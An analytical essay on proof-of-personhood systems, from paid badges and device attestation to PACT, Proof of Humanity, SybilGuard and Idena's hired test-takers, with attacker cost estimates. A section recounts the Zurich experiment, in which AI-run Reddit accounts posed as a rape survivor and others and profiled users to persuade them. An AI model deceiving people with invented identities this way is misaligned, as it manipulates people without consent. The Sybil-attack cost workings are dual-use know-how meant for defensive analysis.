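| Payment card | Nothing extra for people with a bank account, but the site may learn their name | Little, if a bank issues several virtual card numbers to one customer |
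| Paid badge | $8 a month on X and $11.99 on Meta when they launched | The same |
| Document and selfie | A few minutes, and a copy of their face and papers in a contractor's hands | $15 for a generated picture of a document in 2024, plus a matching face |
| Account age | Years of membership | $0.56 for a Reddit account registered in 2022 |
| Behaviour | Nothing, unless the platform flags them by mistake | Software that posts at a human pace |

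Document checks look like the strongest of these, but a site that runs them remotely receives only images. A service called OnlyFake charged $15, the price in the table, for generated pictures of licences and passports, and one of these passed the identity check at the crypto exchange OKX. Document checks also expose honest users to the theft of their identity documents, a risk that attackers with invented papers avoid. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

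A price deters an attacker only if it exceeds what the account is worth. A 26-cent phone number won't stop someone from claiming a second free month of a $10 streaming service. At the British price, numbers for ten thousand petition signatures would cost about $1,000, which a lobbying campaign could easily afford. Ten thousand badges at $8 would cost $80,000 a month, but few honest people would pay $8 to sign a petition. No single price would deter the lobbyist without also deterring the public, so a limit of one per person is more useful than a fee.

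### What a badge certifies

Badges on different platforms look alike but mean different things.

| Platform | What the user does | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| X | Pays for a subscription and confirms a phone number | Someone is paying for the account |
| Meta | Pays for a subscription and submits an identity document | The profile matches a document |
| LinkedIn | Submits a document to a contractor, or confirms a work email address, without charge | A name matches a document, or the person has an address at that employer |
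| Reddit | Unlocks a device, but only if Reddit has flagged the account | A human was probably present |
| Tinder | Records a video selfie, in countries where the company requires one | A live face matches the profile photos |

X's checkmark is weaker evidence of identity than Meta's or LinkedIn's badges. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy "verified" status without the company meaningfully checking who was behind the account. Because Meta's and LinkedIn's badges are better evidence that someone is who they say they are, they are more useful to a recruiter than to an anonymous forum.

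Tinder's video check comes closest to testing uniqueness. The company turns the video into a face map, stores the map, and looks for the same face on other accounts. World makes the same kind of comparison with irises, which are more distinctive than faces, and does so at a larger scale. The check helps Tinder find one person running twenty profiles, but Tinder doesn't use it to issue a credential that a petition site could accept.

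Other sites can rely on few of these badges, because a checkmark is just an image on a profile page that anyone can copy. LinkedIn is an exception. Since 2025 it has let partners such as Adobe display its verification, but the verification comes with a link to the user's professional profile, which is under a legal name. "Sign in with Google" buttons work on far more sites, but they give each site a lasting identifier, and Google learns where the user signs in. A platform could instead issue blind-signed tokens or site pseudonyms, which would hide those visits from it, but a person with several accounts could still get several credentials.

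### The Change My View experiment

On Reddit's Change My View forum, users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who shifts it. In April 2025, its moderators revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly used AI-run accounts to argue there. The accounts posted 1,783 comments in about four months and earned 137 deltas, as The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports.

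The AI accounts in the Reddit experiment used invented identities, including a survivor of statutory rape and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. For some replies, the researchers first had a second model guess the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows that the researchers falsely stated in that model's instructions that the users had given informed consent.

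Novaknown reports that tailored AI replies changed minds 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, against about 3% for human commenters. The two AI rates can't cover all 1,783 AI comments, because those comments earned only 137 deltas, or less than 8%. Even 8% would be more than twice the human rate, if both rates count comments the same way.

Forum members never raised the possibility that AI had written the comments, according to the researchers' draft, quoted in Search Engine Journal. Reddit's own systems removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though the order of events is unclear and 13 survived, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. Novaknown's claim that nobody caught the bots is therefore overstated. Reddit then banned the remaining accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

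The following month Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that outside services would help verify users' humanity, according to Administrata's *Reddit will tighten verification to keep out human-like AI bots*. The policy Reddit adopted in March 2026 applies only to accounts with signs of automation, such as very fast posting, and starts with Face ID and passkeys, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. A passkey is a login key that stays on a device until its owner unlocks it. In a post quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, Reddit concedes that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something". Huffman named World ID as the kind of outside service the internet needs, and called government ID checks the least private and least preferred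 option.

The Zurich accounts, which posted AI-generated comments on Reddit's Change My View, would have passed a passkey check. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers told the moderators that they had reviewed every comment by hand, so a human was always available to touch a sensor. Reddit's rules also let people use AI to write their posts, though Change My View's rules forbid it.

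If Reddit had required a personhood credential and allowed one account per credential, the researchers would have needed 34 people to run 34 accounts. That would have been an obstacle for a small team, but it would not have kept AI-written arguments off the forum, because the accounts together posted only about 15 comments a day, which one account could have posted alone. But a single account could not easily have claimed to be a rape survivor in one thread and a trauma counsellor in the next, because anyone could have opened its history and compared the stories.

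### From a chip to a token

Phone makers offer a different kind of evidence, which needs no account on the site and no action from the user. With device attestation, a manufacturer vouches that a request comes from genuine hardware running approved software. Apple has done this since 2022 with Private Access Tokens, which use the Privacy Pass standard. Alice's phone gets past a CAPTCHA roughly as follows.

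1. **The device.** At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret signing key in a chip that prevents copying.
2. **The request.** Alice opens a site, which asks for a token and names a token issuer that it trusts.
3. **The manufacturer.** Her phone uses the chip to prove to the manufacturer's server that it is genuine. The server also checks that the phone hasn't used up its allowance of tokens.
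4. **The token.** On the manufacturer's word, the token issuer, a separate company, blind-signs a token for the phone.
5. **The site.** The site checks the signature and lets the phone in without a puzzle.

Splitting the roles of manufacturer and token issuer protects Alice's privacy only while the two keep their records separate. Mozilla points out that they can track her if they collude.

The process helps against the cheapest bots. A program on a rented server gets no token because it has no chip, and the allowance slows down any single phone. Mozilla opposes device attestation but accepts Apple's tokens as evidence that such limits work.

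However, none of the five steps involves a person. An attacker could buy a thousand used phones at $60 each, put them on a rack, and have software tap the screens. Every phone would be genuine, so every token would be valid. If a phone lasts three years, it costs about $1.67 a month, and if the manufacturer allows it ten tokens a day, each token costs about half a cent plus electricity. Because the tokens are unlinkable, a site can't tell whether ten accounts were opened from ten phones or from one.

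A site pseudonym for each device would fix the last problem and limit the rack to a thousand accounts per site. But the attacker could reuse the phones on every other site and would soon recover the $60. Many attackers already have the equipment. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says the more reliable phone verifications require "huge banks of phones".

Counting devices would miscount honest people too. Someone with a phone, a tablet and a laptop would count three times, and a family that shares one tablet would count once.

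### PACT and MoLE

PACT, the proposal with the hidden counter described earlier, is meant to keep the limits on use without involving the manufacturer. Cloudflare announced it in June 2026 with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge, according to Tarre's *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* (2026). The underlying architecture is called MoLE in the technical drafts.

PACT relies on something scarce that the user already has. Mozilla's example is a subscription to a VPN, a service that hides its customers' network addresses. Sites often block VPN users as a group because thousands share an address and a few run bots. Under PACT, the VPN company would become an "anchor" and give each paying customer a few endorsements, or single-use anonymous tokens. When Alice visits a shop, her browser trades an endorsement for a credential that works only with the shop's "moderator",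 the party that sets its limits. Issuer blinding hides which anchor vouched for her, and the hidden counter lets the shop raise or lower her individual limit.

Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, give a simple formula for how much abuse gets through. If a malicious user can make X requests before losing a credential and holds E endorsements, that user can make

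X · E

requests in total. The moderator controls X. E depends on how many qualifying accounts the attacker can get and how many endorsements each anchor grants.

Suppose a shop sets X at 50 and accepts an anchor that gives one endorsement a month to every Reddit account more than three years old. Alice has one such account, so she can make 50 bad requests before the shop cuts her off. An attacker who buys ten thousand of the 2022 accounts for $5,550 can make 500,000 bad requests, at about a cent each. That price would ruin a business that copies web pages by the million but would hardly affect someone buying up concert tickets. If the shop also accepts an anchor whose accounts cost 10 cents, the attacker will buy those instead, and the price per bad request will fall to a fifth of a cent.

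Porcelli objects that these anchors cost an attacker the same as they cost a user. This overstates PACT's weakness in one respect, because a user who already has a VPN or email account pays nothing more to use it, while an attacker has to buy every account. It understates the weakness in another, since the SIM market shows that attackers who share an anchor can pay much less than an ordinary customer. Either way, an attacker's second account costs no more than the first, whereas the first personhood credential is free and a second requires another person.

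A cent per request may be enough for PACT, which aims to stop abuse on a scale that no human could manage by hand.

rud.is' *PACT* (2026) makes two further criticisms. The first is that people would farm endorsements, and that the obvious remedy, requiring genuine hardware, would bring back the device attestation that PACT was meant to replace. This seems likely to happen if anchors compete to look trustworthy, since checking the phone is the easiest way for an email provider to make its accounts scarcer. The second is that security researchers, archive crawlers, feed readers and Tor users may have no anchor to vouch for them. Mozilla answers that a site could fall back on a CAPTCHA or a login, so that nobody would be worse off than today. But bots now solve CAPTCHAs better than people do, so a site under attack would be tempted to close that route.

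Porcelli notes that MoLE's protocol draft also allows an endorsement based on a state-signed mobile document. With this stronger anchor, PACT would deliver a government's proof through the browser and inherit the strengths and errors of the government's register. The draft's duplicate check still needs work because it produces the same value on every site, so sites could match their visitors by comparing values.

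### Who gains from a higher count

A platform that issued personhood credentials would have to find its own duplicate accounts, and it may not welcome the result. Meta's annual report for 2023, cited by Porcelli, estimated that duplicates made up 10% of monthly users and false accounts 4%, or roughly 300 million and 120 million accounts in a base of three billion. Meta based these estimates on a limited sample and its own judgement, and it counts harmless accounts, such as pet profiles, as "false". Outsiders can't reproduce the estimates, and Meta stopped publishing Facebook's monthly user count in 2024.

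Advertising gives a platform a reason to remove crude bots but keep duplicate accounts. Advertisers don't want to pay to show ads to bots, so crude bots are bad for business. A real person with two accounts sees ads on both and makes the platform look larger to investors. A limit of one account per person would remove many accounts that are profitable and do no harm. Some people have a good reason for a second account, such as keeping a medical question private from their colleagues.

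Reddit shows how mixed a platform's motives can be. Advertising brought in $847 million of its $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Novaknown. *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that its American weekly users fell in the same quarter. Reddit now plans to make people log in before they can read, and Huffman gives scraping and automated traffic as a key reason, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). That reason is plausible, since Reddit sells access to its posts. But requiring a login also lets Reddit record the interests of previously anonymous readers for advertisers, and because accounts cost only 9 cents each, it won't keep out a determined scraper.

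The conflict would grow if other sites relied on the platform's credential. A platform bans people for breaking its own rules, sometimes by mistake. If a ban also cancelled the credential, someone who lost a Facebook account in a dispute over moderation could no longer sign a petition on another site that required it. The platform could avoid this by keeping the credential valid after a ban, but it would then have to continue serving people it had banned.

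Device makers instead want to sell devices and keep control of the software on them. In 2023 Google abandoned Web Environment Integrity, a proposal that would have let sites learn which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using, with an attester vouching for all three. Mozilla argues that if sites had kept lists of approved browsers, building a new browser would have become virtually impossible. Apple's tokens are more private but also depend on Apple's rules about acceptable software. A real person who installs a different operating system on an old phone, perhaps for privacy, would lose their proof of personhood.

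Mozilla competes with Apple and Google in browsers and has its own reasons to oppose a system run by phone makers. The argument still holds, because a manufacturer that controls attestation can exclude a rival without naming it, by choosing a definition of "genuine" that the rival doesn't meet.

PACT reduces this power without removing it. The MoLE draft comes from three people who work for Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that browser makers could block the use of an anchor until enough people hold its endorsements, because a small group offers little anonymity. This is good for privacy, but it lets browser makers decide when a new issuer may start, and Google could end up deciding this for a competitor. Schlesinger and colleagues also concede that moderators benefit from scale, since one that watches many sites learns more about each visitor's conduct.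 That would favour Cloudflare, given its share of the web's traffic.

### What companies with existing users do well

The argument for platforms as issuers is that they could start very quickly. World took almost three years to verify 18 million people, and a large platform could reach more people than that with one software update. Users would not have to travel, buy a device or learn a new app. Platforms could also serve people whose governments keep poor registers or use them against critics, since these people often have an email account with a foreign company.

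Platforms also monitor accounts after enrolment. A registry office checks a person once and doesn't see how the credential is used afterwards, while a platform may notice that an account has started posting at 4 a.m. in a new language. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, according to Novaknown, and caught most of the Zurich accounts without asking for identity documents. Practitioners interviewed for Ofcom's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity* say that verification checks and extra login steps can dramatically reduce account takeovers, though they add some friction.

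This experience is most useful where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as deciding who skips a CAPTCHA or how many pages a visitor may load. If the platform is wrong about Alice, she solves a puzzle. For petitions, votes and free trials, the platform would have to add a uniqueness check, which most platforms have never run. A face comparison like Tinder's is the obvious candidate. The platform would then hold its users' biometric data alongside their messages, friends and advertising profiles, whereas World, for all its faults, has only the iris codes.

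## Vouching, social graphs and meetings in person

Every issuer described so far relies on an institution. Three other methods try to establish that Alice is one person without a state, a company or a body scan. People who know her can vouch for her. Software can look for suspicious patterns in who knows whom. Or everyone can enrol at the same moment, since nobody can be in two places at once.

Most projects that use these methods come from the cryptocurrency world. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) found that all but one of the systems it reviewed paid members a basic income in cryptocurrency, or aimed to. Like World's tokens, these payments reward anyone who enrols twice.

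### A video, a friend and a deposit

Proof of Humanity, a public list of people, started on the Ethereum blockchain in 2021. The *Proof of Humanity 2.0 Tutorial* from Kleros, the cooperative that maintains the list, gives applicants the following steps.

1. Alice connects a cryptocurrency wallet and submits a name and a photograph of her face.
2. She films herself holding up her wallet's address and saying that she is a real human who has not registered before.
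3. She pays a deposit, which she gets back if her registration succeeds.
4. Someone already on the list vouches that she exists and is not a duplicate.
5. For three and a half days, anyone can challenge her entry, for example by showing that her face already appears under another name. Jurors in Kleros' online court decide the dispute.
6. If she passes, her registration lasts a year, after which she has to apply again.

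According to Kleros' *Proof of Humanity FAQ*, everyone who vouched for an entry loses their own place if the jurors reject it as a duplicate or a stolen identity, so Alice's friend has good reason to be careful.

The video is meant to show that the applicant exists and to let challengers spot a face that appears twice. AI-generated video defeats both purposes, because an attacker can invent a new face and voice for every entry. Kleros replies that detection software will improve too, and that members could vote to require other evidence if fakes became undetectable. A 2023 forum post from the Kleros side of the project, *The way forward for Proof Of Humanity (Origin)*, suggests live video interviews for suspicious applicants. But deepfakes fooled the Arup employee on a live call.

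If the video proves nothing, the system depends on vouching. A member's vouch counts for only one applicant at a time, but this doesn't slow an attacker much. If a member vouches for an invented person and nobody challenges the entry, both profiles can vouch after three and a half days. If every profile keeps vouching for another invented person, there are four profiles after a week and 1,024 after 35 days. The attacker gets each deposit back, though the last round would tie up 512 of them at once. If a challenger exposes one false profile, the system penalizes only whoever vouched for it directly and leaves the other profiles in place.

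Proof of Humanity also gives up the privacy that a personhood credential is supposed to provide. Alice's name, face and voice go on a public list next to her wallet address, so anyone can look up what she owns and whom she has paid. Anyone can also copy the list without breaking into a central database, including a government that wants to know which of its citizens have joined. According to Kleros (2026), developers have finished a first version of a contract that lets members prove in zero knowledge that they are on the list. It would hide which member is visiting a site, but the list would remain public.

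### Counting the links to honest people

BrightID, an app, and SybilGuard, an older academic design, use only the connections between users, not their faces or names. An attacker can freely create a thousand accounts and connect them with one another, but has to deceive or bribe a real user to connect with that person. False accounts should therefore form a cluster with few links to everyone else.

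SybilGuard, published in 2006, turns this premise into a limit. Each user's software follows a fixed forwarding rule, so that a message from one friend always goes on to the same other friend. To judge a newcomer, an established user compares two routes of w steps, one starting from each of them, and accepts the newcomer if the routes cross. In a well-connected network, the routes of two honest users almost always do. A false account's route can reach honest users only through one of the attacker's real links, and all routes that enter through the same link then follow the same path. SybilGuard limits how many accounts can register along a path, so an attacker with g links to honest users gets at most

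g · w

false accounts accepted. In a network of a million users, w is about 2,000. A 2008 refinement called SybilLimit reduces the number of false accounts per link to about 10.

| Honest users deceived or bribed | False accounts accepted by SybilGuard | False accounts accepted by SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 1,000 |

If a bribe costs $5, a false account costs a quarter of a cent under SybilGuard and 50 cents under SybilLimit, about twice the price of an American phone number that passes a platform's text-message check. Both limits hold only if the attacker's links make up a small part of the network.

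Links may cost much less than $5. The computer scientist Bryan Ford points out in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) that many social media users follow back anyone who follows them. Some projects make members stake money on each connection, but like any fee, this deters poor users more than rich attackers.

BrightID's members connect with each other in the app, which signs each connection with the member's private key. Computers across the network share the graph of these connections and analyse it with methods such as SybilRank, according to web3classdao. SybilRank starts from accounts known to be genuine and spreads a fixed amount of trust along the connections for a few rounds. A cluster of false accounts receives only the trust that crosses its few connections to honest users, and that trust is divided among all the accounts in the cluster.

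None of these methods would catch someone who enrols twice through separate social circles. Suppose Alice works at a hospital and sings in a choir, and nobody else belongs to both. She enrols once through eight colleagues and again, on a second phone, through eight singers. All sixteen know her, and none has lied or taken money. The graph now contains two accounts with eight genuine links each and no link between them, as it would if they belonged to two people. Alice can't get a thousand accounts this way, because each one needs its own set of friends. But if many members enrolled twice, the result of a close vote would be unreliable.

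Ford explains that better software wouldn't help, because friends can confirm something they have seen, such as Alice playing the piano, but not that she has no second account, which she could keep from them. He also objects that asking for such confirmation would make friends and colleagues spy on one another, when people have good reasons to show different sides of themselves to different groups. This objection is weaker against a personhood credential, which gives its holder a different pseudonym on every site. Alice's friends would have to vouch only that she hadn't enrolled more than once, though they still couldn't know that.

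Graph analysis can also mistake honest people for false accounts. Ten refugees who arrived together and know one local volunteer look much like ten false accounts connected through one bribed user. The system can require more links, but the refugees may not know anyone else.

Removing the names from a social graph doesn't make it anonymous, because the pattern of someone's connections is often distinctive enough to identify them by comparison with a public social network. A leak could reveal who knows whom, which may be more dangerous for a journalist's sources than the theft of an iris code. In theory the software could analyse the graph in encrypted form, but Ford doubts that this is practical for large networks. Encryption would also prevent people from investigating why the software had rejected someone.

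### One body in one place

Ford prefers an event he calls a pseudonym party, which doesn't depend on who knows whom. A few hundred people gather in a hall or a roped-off part of a park, and at a set time the organisers close the entrances. People leave one by one, and an organiser scans one code from each person's phone. The code is a random number that gives its owner an anonymous token, valid until the next event. Afterwards the organisers publish all the codes, and anyone who watched or filmed the exit can check that there are no more codes than people. Nobody shows an identity document, and people can wear masks.

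With suitable cryptography, a token can produce a different pseudonym for each site, so the design meets both requirements for a personhood credential. It needs no list of holders, because people can't re-enter an event after leaving, and no records carry over to the next one.

If several towns take part, they all have to close their doors at the same instant, which may be noon in one place and 3 a.m. in another. Ford suggests varying the hour or dividing the world into three regions, although with regions a few people near the borders could collect two tokens.

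A dishonest group could also invent an event and publish generated footage of a crowd. Ford proposes a lottery that secretly sends volunteers from other towns to observe. This would take many volunteers, because if they visited only 5% of events each month, an invented event would have a 54% chance of escaping a visit for a year. If they visited 20%, the chance would fall to 7%.

To deter people from buying tokens, Ford would have each person enter a curtained booth, without a recording device, and print one real token and several fake ones. Only that person would know which was real, so a buyer couldn't tell whether the seller's token was fake. This part of the design was still unfinished in 2020.

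The design's main drawback is that everyone has to attend repeatedly. Someone who misses an event because of a night shift at the hospital gets no token for that period, and a government that bans gatherings can stop the events. A town assembly or a student union, whose members already meet, could use pseudonym parties far more easily than a global website could.

Encointer, a cryptocurrency project, uses small groups instead of a crowd. Members meet at the same time in groups of about four, at many randomly chosen places, and confirm one another's presence. Pseudonym Pairs, a related proposal, has members check each other in pairs by video. Small groups are easier to arrange, but Ford points out that when accounts are assigned to groups, one attacker sometimes controls every account in a group and can confirm a meeting that never took place.

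Suppose there are 10,000 honest members, and each account has to attend only half of its meetings because real people get ill and go on holiday. If false accounts make up a share s of the total, a false account meets only other false accounts with probability s in a pair and s³ in a group of four. The attacker has to hire helpers only for enough of the other meetings to reach half.

| False accounts | Share of all accounts | Helpers needed per round, in pairs | Helpers needed per round, in groups of four |
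|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 20% | 750 | 1,230 |
| 5,000 | 33% | 833 | 2,315 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0 | 3,750 |

With pairs, an attacker who controls half of the accounts doesn't need to hire anyone. Groups of four are much safer, but they still let 3,750 people maintain 10,000 accounts. At a pseudonym party, those people would get only 3,750 tokens.

### Tests that everyone takes at once

Idena, a blockchain project, applies the same principle with a simultaneous test instead of a meeting in person. Everyone takes the test in the same few minutes, so a person with two accounts would have to solve two sets of puzzles at once. Each puzzle, called a flip, shows four pictures in two different orders, and the member has to choose the order that tells a sensible story. Members make the flips for one another.

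This limits a person, but a program can take ten thousand tests at once. Idena therefore depends entirely on software failing its picture-story puzzles, called flips. AI now solves most visual puzzles that websites use, and there is little reason to expect flips to be an exception, although a reply to the 2023 post in *The way forward for Proof Of Humanity (Origin)* predicted that they would stay "AI proof for a long while".

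Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, propose keeping online tests useful by making them short and frequent. To stay active, an account would have to pass a new challenge in every period, with only seconds to answer each one. They tested 30 people on 20 challenges of each of four kinds, and gave publicly available AI models the same tasks and time limits.

| Task | People who succeeded | AI models that succeeded | Average time, people | Average time, AI models |
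|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a distorted image | 92% | 12% | 6.2 seconds | 18.4 seconds |
| Short reasoning problem | 85% | 18% | 11.8 seconds | 22.1 seconds |
| Speaking or moving on request | 100% | about 0% | 8.1 seconds | not given |
| Following a moving target | 95% | about 0% | 14.5 seconds | not given |

These results are weak evidence that such tests can keep working. The models often failed because they were slow, and an attacker can fix that with a faster model. The models also ran through standard interfaces, without special equipment for speaking or following a target. Speech software can read a random phrase aloud faster than a person can. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test custom hardware or people working together with AI, and that their tasks will need replacing as AI improves.

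Even the measured success rates of programs are too high for the proposal to work. If each account faced one reasoning problem per period, a program that solved 18% of them could keep 1,800 out of 10,000 false accounts active without human help. If each account had to solve three in a row, and the attempts were independent, only 0.6% of false accounts would stay active, but 39% of honest users would also fail.

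Under the proposal's main theorem, the cost of false accounts grows in proportion to their number, because a person can solve only so many challenges per period. Each account can still be cheap. If the period is a day and a challenge takes 12 seconds, one worker can keep 2,400 accounts active in an eight-hour shift. At $2 an hour, each account costs two-thirds of a cent per day. Issuing all the challenges at once, as Idena does, would stop one worker from serving thousands of accounts, but every honest user would have to be online at that moment.

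*How Polkadot Proof of Personhood Works* (Thiolliere, 2026) describes a newer attempt, the "Humanity" mechanism for the Polkadot blockchain. It combines a recurring game, in which members recognise one another, with proofs that hide their identities. In August 2026 it was still being developed and tested.

### How many people have joined

Proof of Humanity's first version registered almost 19,000 people, according to Kleros' *Proof of Humanity*. World had verified about 18 million by April 2026. Kleros blames the low number of registrations on Ethereum's high fees and conflicts among members, and has moved the second version to a cheaper blockchain. Proof of Humanity's forum had a handful of new posts in November 2026, including one about using graph analysis against false accounts.

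Gitcoin Grants, which distributes money to open-source projects, was once an important customer of BrightID and used it as its first check, according to Optimism's *BrightID*. But since January 2026, a BrightID verification has added nothing to a user's score at Human Passport, a service that combines many kinds of evidence that someone is a unique person (Human Passport's *BrightID Stamp* lists it as a legacy method). BrightID now promotes Aura, in which people confirm that an applicant they know is unique.

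According to Siddarth and colleagues, Idena had over 4,000 members' computers on its network in September 2020, each earning the equivalent of $50 to $60 a month. People who paid for accounts later controlled many of them. Encointer and pseudonym parties have not yet shown that they can enrol even this many people.

Like World, these projects have trouble growing while few sites accept their credentials, and their methods make growth even harder. An applicant to Proof of Humanity has to know someone on the list, and most people don't know any of its 19,000 members. Small systems also attract few serious attackers, so the lack of a known mass fraud at Proof of Humanity or BrightID is weak evidence that they could prevent one if a national petition relied on them.

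### Who controls a registry that nobody owns

No state can veto an enrolment in these projects, but someone still writes the rules, chooses the first members and settles disputes. Proof of Humanity began with a hand-picked group because newcomers needed somebody to vouch for them. SybilRank needs someone to choose the accounts from which trust spreads.

Proof of Humanity gave each registered person one vote on how to run the project. MEDLab's *Proof of Humanity DAO* (2026) describes how the two founding organisations, Kleros and the Democracy Earth Foundation, disagreed about the project's direction. Members argued in rival chat groups and disputed who should moderate them, while the basic-income token lost most of its value within months. Cossar, Merk and colleagues interviewed members and followed their discussions for *Proof of Humanity* (2024), and concluded that the lack of robust democratic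 procedures had deepened the divisions. In November 2022 the members voted to split the project in two. By April 2026 only the version that Kleros supports still seemed active.

One person, one vote also didn't prevent power from concentrating, because members could delegate their votes. In a discussion of the research by BlockchainGov, one member said that collecting delegated votes had polarised the project further in late 2022. Another complained that the project had no neutral arbitrator for disputes involving Kleros.

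Kleros' court gives power to wealthy people more directly. People who want to serve as jurors lock up Kleros tokens, and the court draws them at random in proportion to the amount (Gangemi and Manzano Kharman, 2023, *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum*). Jurors who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose some of their tokens. Someone with half of the locked tokens would fill half of the jury seats on average. The registry therefore gives each person one vote on its rules, but lets a court where wealthier people can have more influence decide who counts as a person. In *[phase 1] HIP 48*, a forum thread about removing a Kleros representative from the project's board, a critic accused token holders of removing people without hard proof. The critic was plainly hostile to Kleros, but the conflict of interest is real.

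BrightID also uses a token for its governance. Such arrangements make it harder for a government to shut an issuer down, but they don't give a rejected applicant an independent court to appeal to, which a citizen turned down by a registry office may have.

Pseudonym parties need less governance because anyone present can count the crowd. If Alice sees an organiser scan the same person twice, she can refuse to sign the list and go to a different event next time. Someone still has to decide which events belong to the federation, and a site's operators have to trust that decision if they have never sent anyone to the events.

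## Credentials that are rented, sold or taken

A uniqueness check can stop Alice from enrolling twice, but it can't stop a stranger from using her credential after paying her, deceiving her or taking her phone. Every signature and proof will still be valid, because a real person enrolled honestly and holds only one credential. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the cost of Sybil attacks, points out that the guarantees of World ID and Privacy Pass hold only if people cannot resell or share the credential. The best evidence of what happens when people can do so comes from Idena, the blockchain project whose members all solve picture puzzles at the same moment.

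### The hired people of Idena

*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studies Idena from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Nikulin, a founder of Idena, and Berman both hold its tokens, but the paper's findings are unflattering to the project. The study combines public transaction records with community posts and private messages from people who ran accounts for others.

By their account, the puzzles kept bots out throughout this period, and nobody could manage more than two or three accounts at once. Idena had also made buying an account risky by locking 20% of each account's earnings as a deposit, which anyone with the account's private key could withdraw by closing the account. A buyer had to trust the seller not to keep a copy of the key and withdraw the deposit after the sale.

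Operators instead hired people to take the test every one to three weeks, and held the keys and collected the rewards themselves. Some recruits used a modified version of Idena's software that hid the key from them. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about finding more than 500 people who would take the tests, or find others to take them, for payment in local currency.

These accounts at first looked independent because each ran on its own server. In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts join openly in pools that shared one server, which made the groups visible. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that an operator held the members' keys:

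- Accounts joined or closed at the same moment, or one straight after another.
- Accounts sent the operator rewards they had earned before joining, when the operator had done nothing for them.
- The operator received an account's deposit when the account closed.
- The operator kept the pool's rewards, often sending them to an exchange.

All 31 pools showed signs of outside control, though two were unclear on some points. Payments between pools suggested that some shared an operator, which left 23 separate operators.

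| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest operators | about 19% | about 24% |
| All 23 operators | at least 40% | about 48% |
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% |

The true share under outside control may be higher, because Ohlhaver and colleagues did not check for the same signs in another 84 pools of 16 to 100 accounts, which together held 21.5% of the network.

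Nobody knows what the recruits earned, since operators paid them outside the blockchain. The paper's figure of $2 to $14 is what each account earned per round, not what its holder received. The paper estimates median wages of $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. If operators paid those rates for half an hour's work, a recruit received $1.09 in Russia or $0.36 in Indonesia, while the median reward was $14. Some recruits may have received nothing. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them or they thought it was a game.

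The 40% figure is good evidence of who held the keys but weaker evidence of exploitation, because some people may have knowingly left their keys with an operator for convenience. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this unlikely, since they found no operators advertising such a service and no customers complaining about one. But someone in Indonesia who was paid cash to solve puzzles might never have visited Idena's forums to complain. Stronger evidence of exploitation is that the Russian and Indonesian operators, who controlled about 14% of accounts, said they paid people. Whether the recruits understood the arrangement makes little difference to a site that wants to count independent people.

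Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that once Idena had made accounts hard to sell, hiring people became the next-best strategy. They argue that a test separating humans from bots doesn't protect against humans whom someone else directs like bots. They prefer many overlapping identity systems, and voting methods that favour proposals supported by groups that usually disagree. They advise against trying to stamp out all coordination, which would require surveillance.

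Idena's cruder defence was to give each pool a single vote. Accounts outside the pools therefore had about 89% of the votes in May 2022, and used them to change the rules. This defence depends on knowing which accounts belong to which pool. Unlinkable credentials would hide the transaction patterns that exposed Idena's pool operators, so a petition site could have the same problem without anyone detecting it.

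### What a verified account costs

World's credentials were on sale before its official launch. In 2023 Gizmodo cited a report that people in China were paying as little as $30 for iris data from Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. World replied that the sellers were supplying verified World IDs, not scans. The Block reports that World then revised its in-person sign-up and replaced fixed QR codes with ones that change, which are presumably harder to forward to a stranger at an Orb. World also let people reclaim a sold ID with a second scan, but acknowledged that these precautions were incomplete.

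In April 2026 the crypto investigator ZachXBT alleged that a black market still existed (Basu, 2026, *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*). Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* gives a price as low as $0.50, but this figure comes from one screenshot, and it is unclear whether an Orb had verified the accounts. World also offers weaker levels of verification, based on a selfie or an official document, according to Biometric Update. The two prices therefore don't show that an iris-verified ID has become sixty times cheaper.

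Prices for hiring people are better documented. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks visible on the marketplace RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. Eight involved credential or account fraud, at a median of $13 per worker, with places for up to 100 workers. Social media manipulation paid a median of $1, with up to 500 places, and impersonation paid $60 an hour. The samples are small and show only what buyers offered, and workers had filled just 295 of 12,049 places. But the tasks had attracted almost 51,000 applications, so there was no shortage of willing people.

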